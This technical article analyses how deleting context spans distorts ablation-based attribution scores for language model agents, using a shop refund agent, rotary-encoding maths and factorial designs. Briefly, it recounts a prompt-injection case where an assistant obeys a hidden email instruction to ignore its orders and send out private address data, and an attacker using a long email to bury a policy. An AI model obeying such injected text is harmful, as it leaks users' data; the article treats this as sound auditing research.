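# Positional confounds in context-ablation attribution for language model agents

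## How ablation attributes an agent's decision to its context

A language model agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as looking up a record, cancelling a booking or moving money, by writing commands that other software carries out. Before each action, the model reads its context, which consists of the operator's instructions, documents, tool outputs and its own earlier steps. Context attribution scores each part of this text, called a span, by how much it contributed to a given action. A span may be a sentence, a document, a tool output or a past step. Many attribution methods rely on ablation, which means withholding a span's content from the model (by deleting, replacing or masking it) and measuring how the probability of the same action changes.

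Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent reads four spans. The first is the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, including a rule that the agent may refund any parcel more than ten days late. The second and third are tool outputs that the shop's software fetches when the chat opens. The second is the record of order 4417, a winter coat, with a note that this customer left five stars after an earlier refund. The third is a tracking record that shows the parcel is twelve days late. The fourth is the customer's request, which asks where the coat is and what the shop can do about it. The agent approves a refund.

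The refund looks correct, but the manager may still want to know why the agent issued it. Perhaps the agent applied the ten-day rule to the tracking record. Perhaps it relied on the note about the five stars, in which case the next customer with a five-star history may get a refund for a parcel that is one day late. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case of the second kind in *The Why Behind the Action*. A user asks for an update on a delayed shipment, and the agent issues a refund because its memory holds past refunds with high scores. Such a run contains no error message, so a search for failures finds nothing.

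### Scoring an action the agent has already taken

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the context and the response's earlier tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) starts from this definition, which also applies directly to an agent's commands. Multiplying many probabilities gives a number close to zero, so researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

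Suppose for simplicity that the refund command has three tokens: the name of the refund tool, the order number and an end marker. With the full context, the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Their product is 0.684, and its natural logarithm is −0.38.

Now the investigator removes the tracking record. She doesn't ask the agent to decide again. She feeds the model the altered context followed by the command it originally wrote, and reads off the probability of each recorded token in its place. This is teacher forcing, a term from the training of language models, where the model also continues from the correct earlier tokens and not from its own guesses. Say the tool name falls to 0.15 and the other two tokens stay where they were. The product is now 0.114, with a logarithm of −2.17. The span's score is the difference:

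score = log p(action | full context) − log p(action | ablated context)

Here the score is 1.79, so the refund was six times as probable with the tracking record as without it. A score near zero means removing the span barely changed the action's probability, and a negative score means removing it made the action more probable. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses this difference for answers to questions, and Qian and colleagues use it for sentences in an agent's history.

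Teacher forcing gives the score in one pass through the model, without sampling noise, and detects shifts too small to change what the agent does. But if the probability of the refund drops from 0.999 to 0.6, the score is about 0.51 even though the agent would still approve the refund more often than not. Only a fresh run can show what the agent would do instead. Teacher forcing also requires access to token probabilities. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that many deployed agents run on closed models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. Its system instead analyses the recorded history with small open models.

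One action can also contain several decisions. In an airline example from the same paper, the choice to cancel a reservation depends on the policy and the user's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the user's request. Similarly, removing the order record in the refund example might leave the choice of tool unchanged but greatly lower the probability of "4417", because the model no longer has a number to copy. An investigator who cares only about the decision to refund can score the tool name alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow this by scoring any chosen part of the response, conditional on the response up to that point.

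### How a transformer reads order

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares one token's query with another token's key to get a match score, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The network repeats this process in many successive layers.

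The attention computation itself does not use token order. Li (2026) shows in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that if P shuffles the tokens X, then Attn(PX) = P Attn(X), so a shuffled input produces the same outputs in shuffled order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example that a model without position information could not tell "the cat sat on the mat" from "mat the on sat cat the".

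Transformers get information about token order in two ways. The first is causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. "Causal" here refers to sequence, not to cause and effect. In the refund case, the network can use the ten-day rule when it processes the tracking record, but it processes the rule without access to anything the customer wrote. Only the command comes after all four spans and can draw on all of them.

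In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that causal attention alone biases a deep network towards the start of its input, whatever the text there says. Later tokens attend to an early token directly and also receive its information through the tokens in between. As the number of layers approaches infinity, the first token's share of the influence approaches one. The theorem concerns an idealised stack of attention layers, so it gives the direction of the bias but not its size in any working model.

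The second source of order is position encoding, which feeds each token's place in the sequence into the calculation. The best-known kind is rotary encoding, from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. It treats the numbers in a query or key as pairs, and each pair as an arrow on a plane. A query at position m turns through an angle mθ, and a key at position n turns through nθ. When the network compares the two, only the difference between the angles survives:

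match = qᵀ R((n − m)θ) k

where q and k are the query and key before rotation, and R is the rotation. Different pairs use different values of θ, so some arrows turn quickly from one token to the next and others barely move over hundreds of tokens. If two tokens both shift by 300 places, this comparison between them comes out the same for a given q and k. If only one of them shifts, it comes out different, even though neither word has changed.

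Nearer tokens do not necessarily count for more. Su and colleagues list a decay of dependency with distance among the method's properties, but Li warns against reading this as a rule. The underlying sines and cosines oscillate, so a tendency that appears after summing over many values of θ need not hold for a particular query, key and distance. We therefore can't tell from the encoding alone whether moving the ten-day rule closer to the decision will strengthen its effect.

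*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes encodings based on relative distance as the industry standard, but some recent models, such as Kimi K3, leave explicit position encoding out of the layers that read the whole context. These models still retain information about order because their other layers mix information locally. This makes neighbouring tokens resemble each other more than distant ones, and the layers without encoding can use that resemblance as a sign of distance. Dawes and colleagues found this effect in models of up to 350 million parameters, and it strengthened during training.

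The choice of encoding may still affect how much order matters. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) compared 22 open-weight models and found that models that vary the encoding between layers rely more on meaning when retrieving information from context than models that use rotary encoding throughout. In pre-training experiments, removing rotary encoding from the global layers produced this shift, but a local attention window alone did not. Position effects measured in an older, all-rotary model are therefore weak evidence of how large those effects are in a newer hybrid.

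### What caused the action and what supports it

"Attribution" has two meanings in this literature, and they can lead to opposite answers about the same refund. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) named them. Corroborative attribution means finding sources that support an output, while contributive attribution means finding sources that led the model to produce it.

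*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard test for corroborative attribution. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary reader would accept "According to P, s". The paper's example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 passes the test, because a reader can calculate his age from the dates. As Worledge and colleagues note, the same sources would support the same sentence whichever model wrote it. *LMLineage* (2026), a tool that runs alongside an agent, does corroborative attribution by matching each output sentence to the input documents that support it and attaching a confidence.

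Contributive attribution depends on the model. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, asking how the output would differ had the model never trained on a given source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to context and explain why it needs to be treated separately from a search for supporting text. When a model misreads a fact and writes something false, that search may find nothing, whereas a contributive method should identify the misread fact.

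In the refund case, the ten-day rule and the tracking record together support the decision, as anyone can check by reading them. If the agent would have approved the refund based on the five-star note alone, the rule still supports the decision but did not cause it. The positional problem arises with the contributive question, because answering that question by ablation requires altering the context and rerunning the model.

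### Missing information or new arrangement

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines tokens as influencing a model if removing them would substantially affect what it generates. Taken literally, this definition leaves no room for error, because whatever change we measure after deleting the order record is the record's influence. But the shop's manager wants to know what the agent did with the information in the record, not what happens when someone cuts the record out of the prompt and closes the gap.

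Suppose the order record is 300 tokens long. Deleting it removes the five-star note, but it also moves the ten-day rule 300 tokens closer to the decision and puts the system prompt next to the tracking record. If the probability of the refund then changes, either the missing information or the new arrangement could be the cause. The positional confound is the part of a score that comes from moved or rearranged text. It can inflate a score or hide a real effect. For example, a note that pushed the agent towards a refund would score near zero if the rule, now closer, made up for the loss. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use deletion, but call it a "design choice" and mention placeholder text as an alternative.

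To check attribution scores against human judgement, Qian and colleagues had five annotators mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept those that all five agreed on. This is a reasonable test of whether a method finds the relevant text. But annotators judge likely influence from what a sentence says, so they cannot tell how much of its score comes from the shift in position of later text when the sentence is removed.

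Wrong attribution scores can lead engineers to fix the wrong part of an agent. In another of Qian and colleagues' cases, an assistant opens an email and obeys a hidden instruction to ignore its orders and send out private address data. Their method ranks the injected sentence highest. If a harmless neighbouring line had scored higher because removing it rearranged the prompt, an engineer might have filtered out that line and left the weakness in place.

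Auditors ask a wider range of questions. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 audit queries about which policy governed an action, where a parameter came from, how a failure spread and what led to unsafe behaviour. They argue that successful actions need tracing too, since tracing a correct-looking action can reveal whether the agent enforces the operator's policy. At the shop, an inflated score for the ten-day rule would lead an auditor to conclude that the policy controls the decision when the five-star note does, so the shop would keep paying refunds it never meant to allow.

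Attribution could also help decide how to pay publishers. Search engines that answer questions directly send fewer readers to the pages they draw on. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, cite an estimate that click-through rates are 62% lower when Google's AI Overviews appear. They propose scoring each source's contribution to an answer so that providers can receive a fair share. Google already pays some publishers by other methods. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, report that it has been expanding a scheme that pays publishers by value. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, reports that one early participant earns more than $1 million a year, and asks what determines the payout and who can check it.

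If a payment scheme scored pages by removing them from the prompt, a publisher's income would depend partly on where the search system had placed its page. Worledge and colleagues argue that paying creators fairly requires consistent attributions, but a removal score can be consistent and still wrong, because repeating the calculation with the same pages in the same order reproduces the same positional error.

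## What deleting a span changes besides its information

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing what agents do, includes a leave-one-out baseline. The baseline removes one component from a trajectory (the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls, tool outputs and actions) and measures how far the average log-probability per token of the target behaviour falls. The paper writes the shortened trajectory in set notation, as τ \ {cᵢ}. Removing a member from a set leaves the other members unchanged, but a prompt is a sequence, so removing a span also changes the positions and neighbours of the remaining spans, and sometimes their meanings.

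Suppose an agent's prompt contains a 200-token system prompt, three tool outputs A, B and C of 300, 400 and 300 tokens, and a 50-token question. An investigator deletes B.

### Total length

The prompt shrinks from 1,250 tokens to 850. One consequence follows from the fact that attention weights sum to one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the weight on a piece of evidence as

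a\* = e^(s\*) / (e^(s\*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

where s\* is the evidence's match score and the sⱼ are the scores of all other tokens. Deleting B takes its terms out of the sum. If B held a fifth of the attention in some part of the network and the other scores stayed the same, the weight on every remaining token would rise by a quarter.

How much the change in context length matters depends on the content of the deleted tokens. Liu hid a sentence giving the "secret code" of a river among up to 32,000 tokens of other text and asked small models for the code. When the other text was neutral, such as random numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model found the code at least 96% of the time. When it consisted of similar sentences about secret codes, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026)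 also suggests that length alone has a small effect. Adding filler such as "The sky is blue" to each item in a batch increased the item's length from about 136 tokens to 326, and success rates stayed broadly similar.

On reasoning tasks, extra context can lower accuracy even when the model can still retrieve the problem. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between a problem and its question. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Whitespace can also cause failures. In one example, a model read that x1 is 100 and x2 equals x1, followed by 25,000 spaces and then the question. It repeated both facts but concluded that it didn't know x2. The effect varied widely among the closed models in the study. With 30,000 tokens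 of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the exam questions and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6.

These are older or small models, and 400 tokens is a small cut. But a single web page or log file in an agent's context can run to many thousands of tokens, so deleting one could change a score just by shortening the context.

### Distances across the gap

Deleting B brings everything before the gap 400 tokens closer to everything after it. Spans on the same side of the gap keep their distances. Counting from the last token of the earlier span to the first token of the later one gives these figures:

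| Pair of spans | Distance with B | Distance without B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt to A | 1 | 1 |
| System prompt to C | 701 | 301 |
| A to C | 401 | 1 |
| System prompt to question | 1,001 | 601 |
| A to question | 701 | 301 |
| C to question | 1 | 1 |

Rotary encoding compares tokens by their relative distance, so the rotation between A and the question changes by 400θ in each pair of numbers. In the original scheme, θ runs from 1 down to about 0.0001, so the angle changes by 400 radians (63 full turns plus 238 degrees) in the fastest pair and by about 2 degrees in the slowest. The match between a word in A and a word in the question can therefore rise or fall. The rotation between C and the question does not change.

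Older models such as BERT and GPT-2 use absolute encoding, which gives each position in the sequence its own list of numbers and adds that list to the token there. Deleting B leaves A at positions 201–500 but moves C from 901–1,200 to 501–800, and the question moves with it. Every token in C and the question therefore receives different numbers, even though the distance between C and the question hasn't changed. Deletion thus disturbs every token after the gap under absolute encoding, whereas under rotary encoding it disturbs pairs of tokens on opposite sides of the gap.

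*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) shows that a dense retriever's position bias can depend heavily on its position numbers. Dense retrievers are search models that turn queries and documents into vectors and rank documents by similarity. The researchers trained BERT on documents whose relevant passage was always at the beginning, or always at the end, and it came to favour that part. When they set the position numbers to zero and froze them before training, the preference almost disappeared, and the model could still retrieve documents.

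In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, say 512 including itself, so deleting a span can bring earlier text into range. With B in place, the first token of the question can attend back to place 690, which covers all of C and the last 211 tokens of B but nothing in A. Without B, the same window covers all of C and the last 211 tokens of A, which is most of A. Even with B in place, some information from A can reach the question, because models with such layers usually have others that read the whole context, and information can also pass from window to window through successive layers. But deleting B changes the route by which A's content reaches the question, and deleting a slightly longer or shorter B would have changed it by a different amount.

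### Rank, neighbours, labels and references

Deleting B makes C the second tool output instead of the third. A is still first, but it is now second-last instead of third-last. Rank can change even when distance barely does. If B were a single line, deleting it would hardly move the other outputs, but C would still move up one place. A model could learn from its training data to favour a place in the order. Yu and colleagues trained eight retrievers with quite different architectures, and each came to favour the part of the document where the answer had appeared in its training examples.

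Deleting B also makes A and C adjacent. If A ends with a table of late parcels and C opens with a table of returned ones, a paragraph in B may have been the only text separating the two tables.

Deleting a document can also change the labels on the documents after it. Suppose the software labels outputs A, B and C "Document 1", "Document 2" and "Document 3", and the agent's recorded answer cites Document 3. If the software renumbers after deleting B, C becomes Document 2. The recorded "3" then matches no document, and its probability may fall sharply even if B had no bearing on the answer. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in their tests of search-based answers by giving each document an identifier that stays fixed through every deletion. The drawback is that the list then skips from 1 to 3, and a model might infer that something is missing.

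Some of the remaining text may also refer to the deleted span. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and then "He" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. Similarly, if A in an agent's context ends with "the record below is out of date", deleting B makes the warning apply to C.

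In stories, this effect is detectable but small on average. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, removed one earlier sentence at a time and measured how much worse a model predicted a later passage. After he allowed for distance, the first one or two sentences of fiction mattered slightly more than others, which is consistent with the harm of losing sentences that introduce characters. Transcripts of talks showed no such difference. However, an average can hide a few large effects, and in an audit of one refund, a "He" that seems to refer to the wrong person after the deletion could account for the deleted span's entire score.

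Replacing the span with filler of equal length restores the distances and can keep the rank and the labels, but it doesn't restore the pronoun's original referent. "He" would refer to John instead of Charlie whether the sentence about Charlie were deleted or replaced with blanks.

### A toy game

An invented example with two tool outputs makes the problem easy to calculate. Suppose the shop now keeps its refund rule in a policy file, so that the rule reaches the agent as a tool output. Tool output 1 contains no information, perhaps a line saying that a connection opened successfully. Tool output 2 holds the refund rule. The value is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the prompt favours a refund:

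| Tool outputs, in prompt order | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 0.6 |
| 2, 1 | 1 |

The rule has its full effect when it comes first and a weaker effect when it comes second. These figures are hypothetical and illustrate a simple case of position bias, the tendency to use the same content more or less depending on where it appears. Real models show this bias in different forms and to different degrees.

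The agent reads output 1 and then output 2, so the value is 0.6. Deleting output 1 moves the rule into first place and raises the value to 1. Using plain differences, without logarithms, the score of output 1 is

0.6 − 1 = −0.4

An auditor who read this score would conclude that output 1 was evidence against the refund, although it doesn't mention refunds. If the outputs had come in the opposite order, deleting output 1 would have left the value at 1, giving it a score of 0. The same empty line therefore scores −0.4 or 0, depending on whether it comes before or after the rule.

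### Splitting a deletion score in two

To separate the lost information from the changed arrangement, we need a third measurement in which the content is gone but the rest of the prompt stays in place. A placeholder, meaning neutral text or padding where the span stood, can supply it. Then

full − deleted = (full − placeholder) + (placeholder − deleted)

The content part is the value with the full prompt minus the value with the placeholder prompt, and the arrangement part is the value with the placeholder prompt minus the value with the span deleted. In the toy game, a placeholder of the same length keeps the rule in second place, and if the placeholder has no effect of its own, the value stays at 0.6. The content part is then 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the arrangement part is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the whole score comes from the change in position.

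This split is an algebraic identity, not yet a measurement, because the two sides agree whatever number is in the middle. Suppose the investigator used a row of question marks as the placeholder, and this disrupted the model's behavior enough to lower the value to 0.5. The content part would now be 0.1 and the arrangement part −0.5. If she instead used a single short word, which let the rule move closer to the start, and the value came out at 0.8, both parts would be −0.2. The parts add up to −0.4 in all three versions, so we can't tell from the total which placeholder was right.

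Liu's retrieval experiment is a real example of the same ambiguity. At 32,000 tokens, neutral filler lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's log-probability for the right answer by a median of 0.004 nats (natural-log units) compared with a short prompt that had no filler. Deleting the filler would give it a score of about −0.004, which is practically zero. Liu also kept the filler in its place in the sequence but used an attention mask to stop all later tokens from attending to it. This lowered the log-probability by 1.20 nats, making the right answer about a third as probable. If the masked prompt is the middle measurement, the filler gets a content part of about +1.2 and an arrangement part of about −1.2, though it was only a string of random numbers. If the middle measurement uses another neutral text instead, both parts are close to zero.

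Liu's explanation is that masking leaves a long stretch of empty positions, which never occurs in training. The damage depended on the model, and was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats in a version with 0.5 billion parameters. Research on ablating parts of a network faces a similar problem. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) lists the choice of what to substitute for a removed component among the known reasons why ablations can lead to different conclusions about what the component did.

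A split is therefore only meaningful together with the placeholder that produced it. If several unlike placeholders give similar parts, there is some reason to trust the split. If one gives +1.2 for a part and another gives 0, the result mostly reflects the choice of placeholder. Choosing good placeholders also requires care.

Comparing deletion with replacement can still be informative when the results agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues made this comparison in experiments on search-based answers, using neutral replacement text of matching length. As the number of documents grew, their measure of how much the model used each document declined at nearly the same rate under both methods, with an elasticity (the percentage change in use for each 1% increase in documents) of −0.104 for deletion and −0.112 for replacement. They concluded that shifts in text position don't drive the scores. This goes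 a little further than the figures allow, because an error that inflated every score by the same proportion would leave the elasticity unchanged, and errors in opposite directions could cancel in the average. The same experiments provide more direct evidence from document rankings. Ranking by deletion found slightly more of the documents needed for an answer than ranking by replacement, with gains over a random order of 14.4 and 13.4 percentage points, respectively. Deletion evidently works for finding useful documents in such a collection, but neither comparison limits how wrong an individual document's score can be.

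Even without positional effects, the content part of a deletion score may not identify the source of a claim. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion scores can do this. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scores reached between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. The content part measures how much the output's probability depended on the span given everything else in the prompt. If another document or the model's own memory can supply the same fact, deleting the true source hardly lowers the claim's probability, so that source can score near zero even if the model relied on it.

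### When later text has already read the span

Information and arrangement are harder to separate inside the model. Because of causal attention, deleting B doesn't change the model's internal representations of the system prompt and A. But C comes after B, so the model processed C with B in context, and deleting B can change how C is represented.

Suppose B specifies that the amounts in the next record are in cents, and C gives a refund limit of 5,000. In the full prompt, the model's internal representation of "5,000" may already reflect a limit of 50 dollars. The command at the end could then use B's information without reading B directly. When the investigator deletes B, the model reprocesses C without it, and the limit becomes 5,000 dollars.

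Deleting B changes the record of C partly because information from B reached the decision through C. The record also changes because C now directly follows A and is 400 tokens closer to the system prompt. Both kinds of change affect the same numbers, so inspecting the record of C doesn't separate them.

One way to separate information from arrangement is to imagine replacing B with different text of the same length. If the record of C changes when "cents" becomes "dollars", the change depends on B's content and counts as information. If the record changes in the same way whatever 400 tokens come before C, the change counts as arrangement. A placeholder run applies this rule roughly, because the model processes C again with the placeholder in front of it. The effect of the missing "cents" is then correctly counted in the content part.

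A mask can measure only a span's direct influence if it hides the span from some later tokens but not others. Liu's mask hid the filler from all later tokens. A mask that hid B only from the final command would leave "cents" in the record of C, and B might seem to have no influence. The result would correctly show that the command did not depend directly on B, but it would miss B's influence through C. *Beyond receptive fields* reports a related problem in networks that label sequences. Removing a component there could also remove a path that other parts of the network shared, and the effects of both removals were attributed to the component.

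Information can also pass through text that the model has already written. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. A score for the age may show no link to the document that gave his birth year, because the model can calculate the age from its own previous sentence. An agent that writes notes before acting will routinely use its own text in this way.

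The rule does not fit every case. If B says "where records disagree, follow the last one", its content makes the position of C matter. Replacing B removes that instruction, so the resulting change depends on both content and arrangement. No placeholder can separate the two, and it would be more accurate to report a joint effect than to attribute the change to either one alone.

### When position is part of the question

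A deletion score still correctly measures the effect of deleting a span. In the toy game, the prompt favours a refund more strongly without output 1, so an engineer deciding whether to keep that output should use the −0.4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use scores in a similar way. They keep only the highest-scoring sources, generate the answer again from the shorter context, and find that answers to questions improve. When the plan is to delete text, the score should include any benefit from bringing the remaining text closer together.

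An attacker could also send the shop's agent a long, harmless-looking email to push the refund rule to a position where the model uses it less. A method that removed every effect of position would not identify the email as the cause, so the security team would miss it.

A span's own position can also affect the result, separately from the movement of other text. Yu and colleagues measured how much a document's vector changed when they deleted its first, middle or last third. In a version of Qwen3-0.6B without retrieval training, deleting the last third changed the vector by 0.102, and deleting either of the others changed it by 0.010 to 0.014. After training on documents with the answer at the beginning, deleting the first third had the largest effect, at 0.257. If an agent relied on the five-star note because it came last, the note still influenced the refund, and an auditor asking about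 that refund should count it. A shop that wants to know whether such notes will sway its agent in general has to test them in other positions.

Position is a confound when the score is meant to measure how the agent used the information in a span, or when someone will apply the score to prompts with a different layout. Both conditions hold for most audits and for any scheme that pays publishers. They hold less clearly for an agent's own history, where the order of events can itself be information.

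### Scoring a span that says nothing

The toy game suggests a simple test. Take a real prompt, insert a span with no information relevant to the action, and score it by deletion like any other. Deleting it restores the original prompt, so its score is

log p(action | prompt with the empty span) − log p(action | original prompt)

If a method measured only information, deleting an empty span, one that carries no information, would give a score of zero. Any other score is an estimate of how large the method's error can be at that position and length. Repeating the test at the positions and lengths of real spans gives a range of scores for empty text. If empty spans in the second slot score between −0.4 and 0.3, a score of 0.2 for a real document in that slot is weak evidence that the agent used it.

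*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) uses similar reasoning to study citations. It plants words in a passage and counts how often models cite that passage. Because a model may cite the passage anyway, the study subtracts the citation rate from a control run without the planted words. In one condition, the experimenters also had to swap in a foreign passage to hold the words, which changed two things at once. They couldn't work out the control rate for this condition in advance, so they had to measure it. Models cited the foreign passage without the planted words in 17 of 7,625 control runs, or 0.2%, so the side effect of the swap was negligible in this case.

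The test's weakness is that no text is perfectly empty. Barenholtz fed language models sequences of random tokens and found that their predictions still improved as more random tokens came before, presumably because the models adjusted to the kind of text they were reading. He corrected for this by subtracting the result for the same words in scrambled order, which removes whatever the words contribute regardless of order. On Liu's exam questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 59.1% correctly without filler and 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, but only 36% with the same length of whitespace. Someone testing only with whitespace would have blamed length for what was largely a reaction to whitespace. It is safer to use several kinds of empty text and report how much their scores differ.

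### Crossing presence with position

The empty-span test shows that a method can go wrong, but it doesn't correct the score of a real document. For that, the investigator can vary presence and position separately, in what statisticians call a factorial design. In the toy game this takes four runs:

| | Rule stands first | Rule stands second |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 present | 1 | 0.6 |
| Output 1 absent | 1 | 0.6 |

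When output 1 is absent, the rule can be second only if a placeholder comes first, and the table's values again hold only if that placeholder has no effect of its own. The effect of output 1's content, read down either column, is 0, and the effect of moving the rule, read across either row, is 0.4. Deletion compares the top right cell with the bottom left, so it changes both factors at once and attributes the sum of their effects to output 1.

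The two effects in the table simply add up, but often they won't. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), an unrelated experiment, compared the lengths of English and Norwegian answers to prompts in each language. English answers were about 224 words longer than Norwegian ones after an English prompt, but about 76 words shorter after a Norwegian prompt. The average effect of answering in English is therefore about 74 extra words, which describes neither case. Similarly, if a tool output strengthened the case for a refund when it stood before the rule but weakened it when it stood after, its average score would describe neither position, and the investigator should report the two effects separately.

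A real prompt also changes in ways the table doesn't show. Putting output 1 after the rule moves output 1 as well as the rule, and leaving output 1 out of the bottom left cell shortens the prompt. A second placeholder after the rule would restore the length, but two cells would then depend on placeholders.

### Dividing the variance

With more than two positions to test, it helps to summarize how much position matters compared with content. Yu and colleagues show one way to do this, though they studied retrievers rather than agents. They divided each document into three segments, one of which held the answer to a query. They placed that segment at the beginning, middle or end of the document and left the query unchanged. The answer could originally come from any of the three segments, so the design had nine cells, one for each combination of the answer's original location, which they call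 its content role, and the position where they placed it. In each cell, they measured how high the retriever ranked the right document on a scale from 0 to 100 points.

If mᵢⱼ is the average for origin i at position j, m̄ⱼ the average for position j over all origins, and m̄ the average of all nine cells, the share of variance due to position is

3 Σⱼ (m̄ⱼ − m̄)² / Σᵢⱼ (mᵢⱼ − m̄)²

The share due to content is calculated the same way, with content and position swapped, and the rest is the interaction between them. If the 3 in the toy table were a 2, position would account for all of the variance.

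Position accounted for 66.8% to 97.9% of the variance for retrievers trained on answers in one part of the document, and moving the same text could shift the ranking score by as much as 37.7 points. When the training answers were spread equally across all three parts, position accounted for at most 2.1%, and moving the text shifted the score by less than one point. Percentages like these should be read alongside the absolute differences, because position would still account for all of the variance in the toy table if the rule lost only 0.004, rather than 0.4, by standing second.

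An agent study could use the same design by putting each of three tool outputs in each of three slots and recording the log-probability of the action. The retriever percentages wouldn't carry over, since a retriever compares vectors and takes no actions. The study would also need to arrange the other text carefully. In their main design, Yu and colleagues reversed the order of the two remaining segments so that every cell involved the same amount of shuffling. When they kept the natural order instead, the share due to position for one model on a set of web documents fell from 69% to 22.1%.

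## Evidence that position changes outputs and attribution scores

Deleting part of the context can move other text, but this can distort an attribution score only if the model is sensitive to position. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) provides the best-known evidence of this sensitivity. Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the prompt. Models generally did better when it was near the beginning or end, and GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when it was in the middle.

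### Smaller gaps in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, report that figure and repeat the design with newer models. Their prompts held 20 documents, with the answer in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. Each model answered 500 questions per language at each position. The table gives the gap between a model's best and worst positions, in percentage points, when it answered without extended reasoning:

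| Model | English | Average of English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Most models still did better with the answer at either end. But a 2.1-point gap is only about ten questions out of 500, and picking the best and worst of five positions after the fact tends to exaggerate the gap, so the true effect for the largest models in English could be close to zero. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4 still had a gap of 6.2 points, so size alone doesn't remove the bias.

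Accuracy varied less with position when the two DeepSeek models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which this thinking mode helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In about two thirds of them, the model without thinking mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or to cite the most relevant one.

When a model writes out the relevant facts before answering, it also moves them closer to its answer, and this change in position can help by itself. When Du and colleagues put 26,250 tokens of essays between the facts and the question in maths problems, Mistral-7B solved 35.5% of them. It solved 66.7% when it first recited the facts and then worked from the recited version.

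An agent that reasons before acting may therefore choose well wherever the evidence appears in the context. Its attribution scores could still be unstable, because those computed with teacher forcing also reflect shifts in probability that don't change the answer.

### Harder tasks and shorter evidence

Li and colleagues filled their prompts with randomly chosen documents, which seldom compete with the right one. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) used a harder test, placing a maths problem among filler that included worked solutions, in prompts of about 8,000 tokens. With the problem in the middle, accuracy was 4% for a Qwen model, 22% for MiMo-v2-Flash and 40% for Kimi k2.5. Stating the problem twice in the middle raised Kimi to 92% and MiMo to 70% but left Qwen at 4%. With one copy in the middle and another at the end, all nine models scored within 4 percentage points of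 their accuracy with a single copy at the end. Each condition had only 50 problems, so small differences mean little, but Kimi's rise from 40% to 92% is far outside sampling error.

In the version with two copies of the problem, removing the middle copy changes accuracy by at most 4 points, because the problem is still at the end. If the end copy is removed instead, the problem remains only in the middle, where Qwen solved 4%. Ablation would therefore give the middle copy a score close to zero and the end copy a very high one, although their wording is the same. This difference comes mainly from where each copy stands, not from other text moving up, so an auditor asking about this particular prompt should count it. An auditor who took the scores to measure what the text contributes in general would be wrong about both copies.

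The evidence an agent needs is often short, such as one line of policy or one date in a tracking record. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the evidence matters. They prepared each answer-bearing document in three sizes and placed it among about 20,000 tokens of related but unhelpful documents. For a question about the location of a genetic variant, the small version was one sentence with the answer. The medium version added the database query that produced the answer, and the large version also added the rows the query returned.

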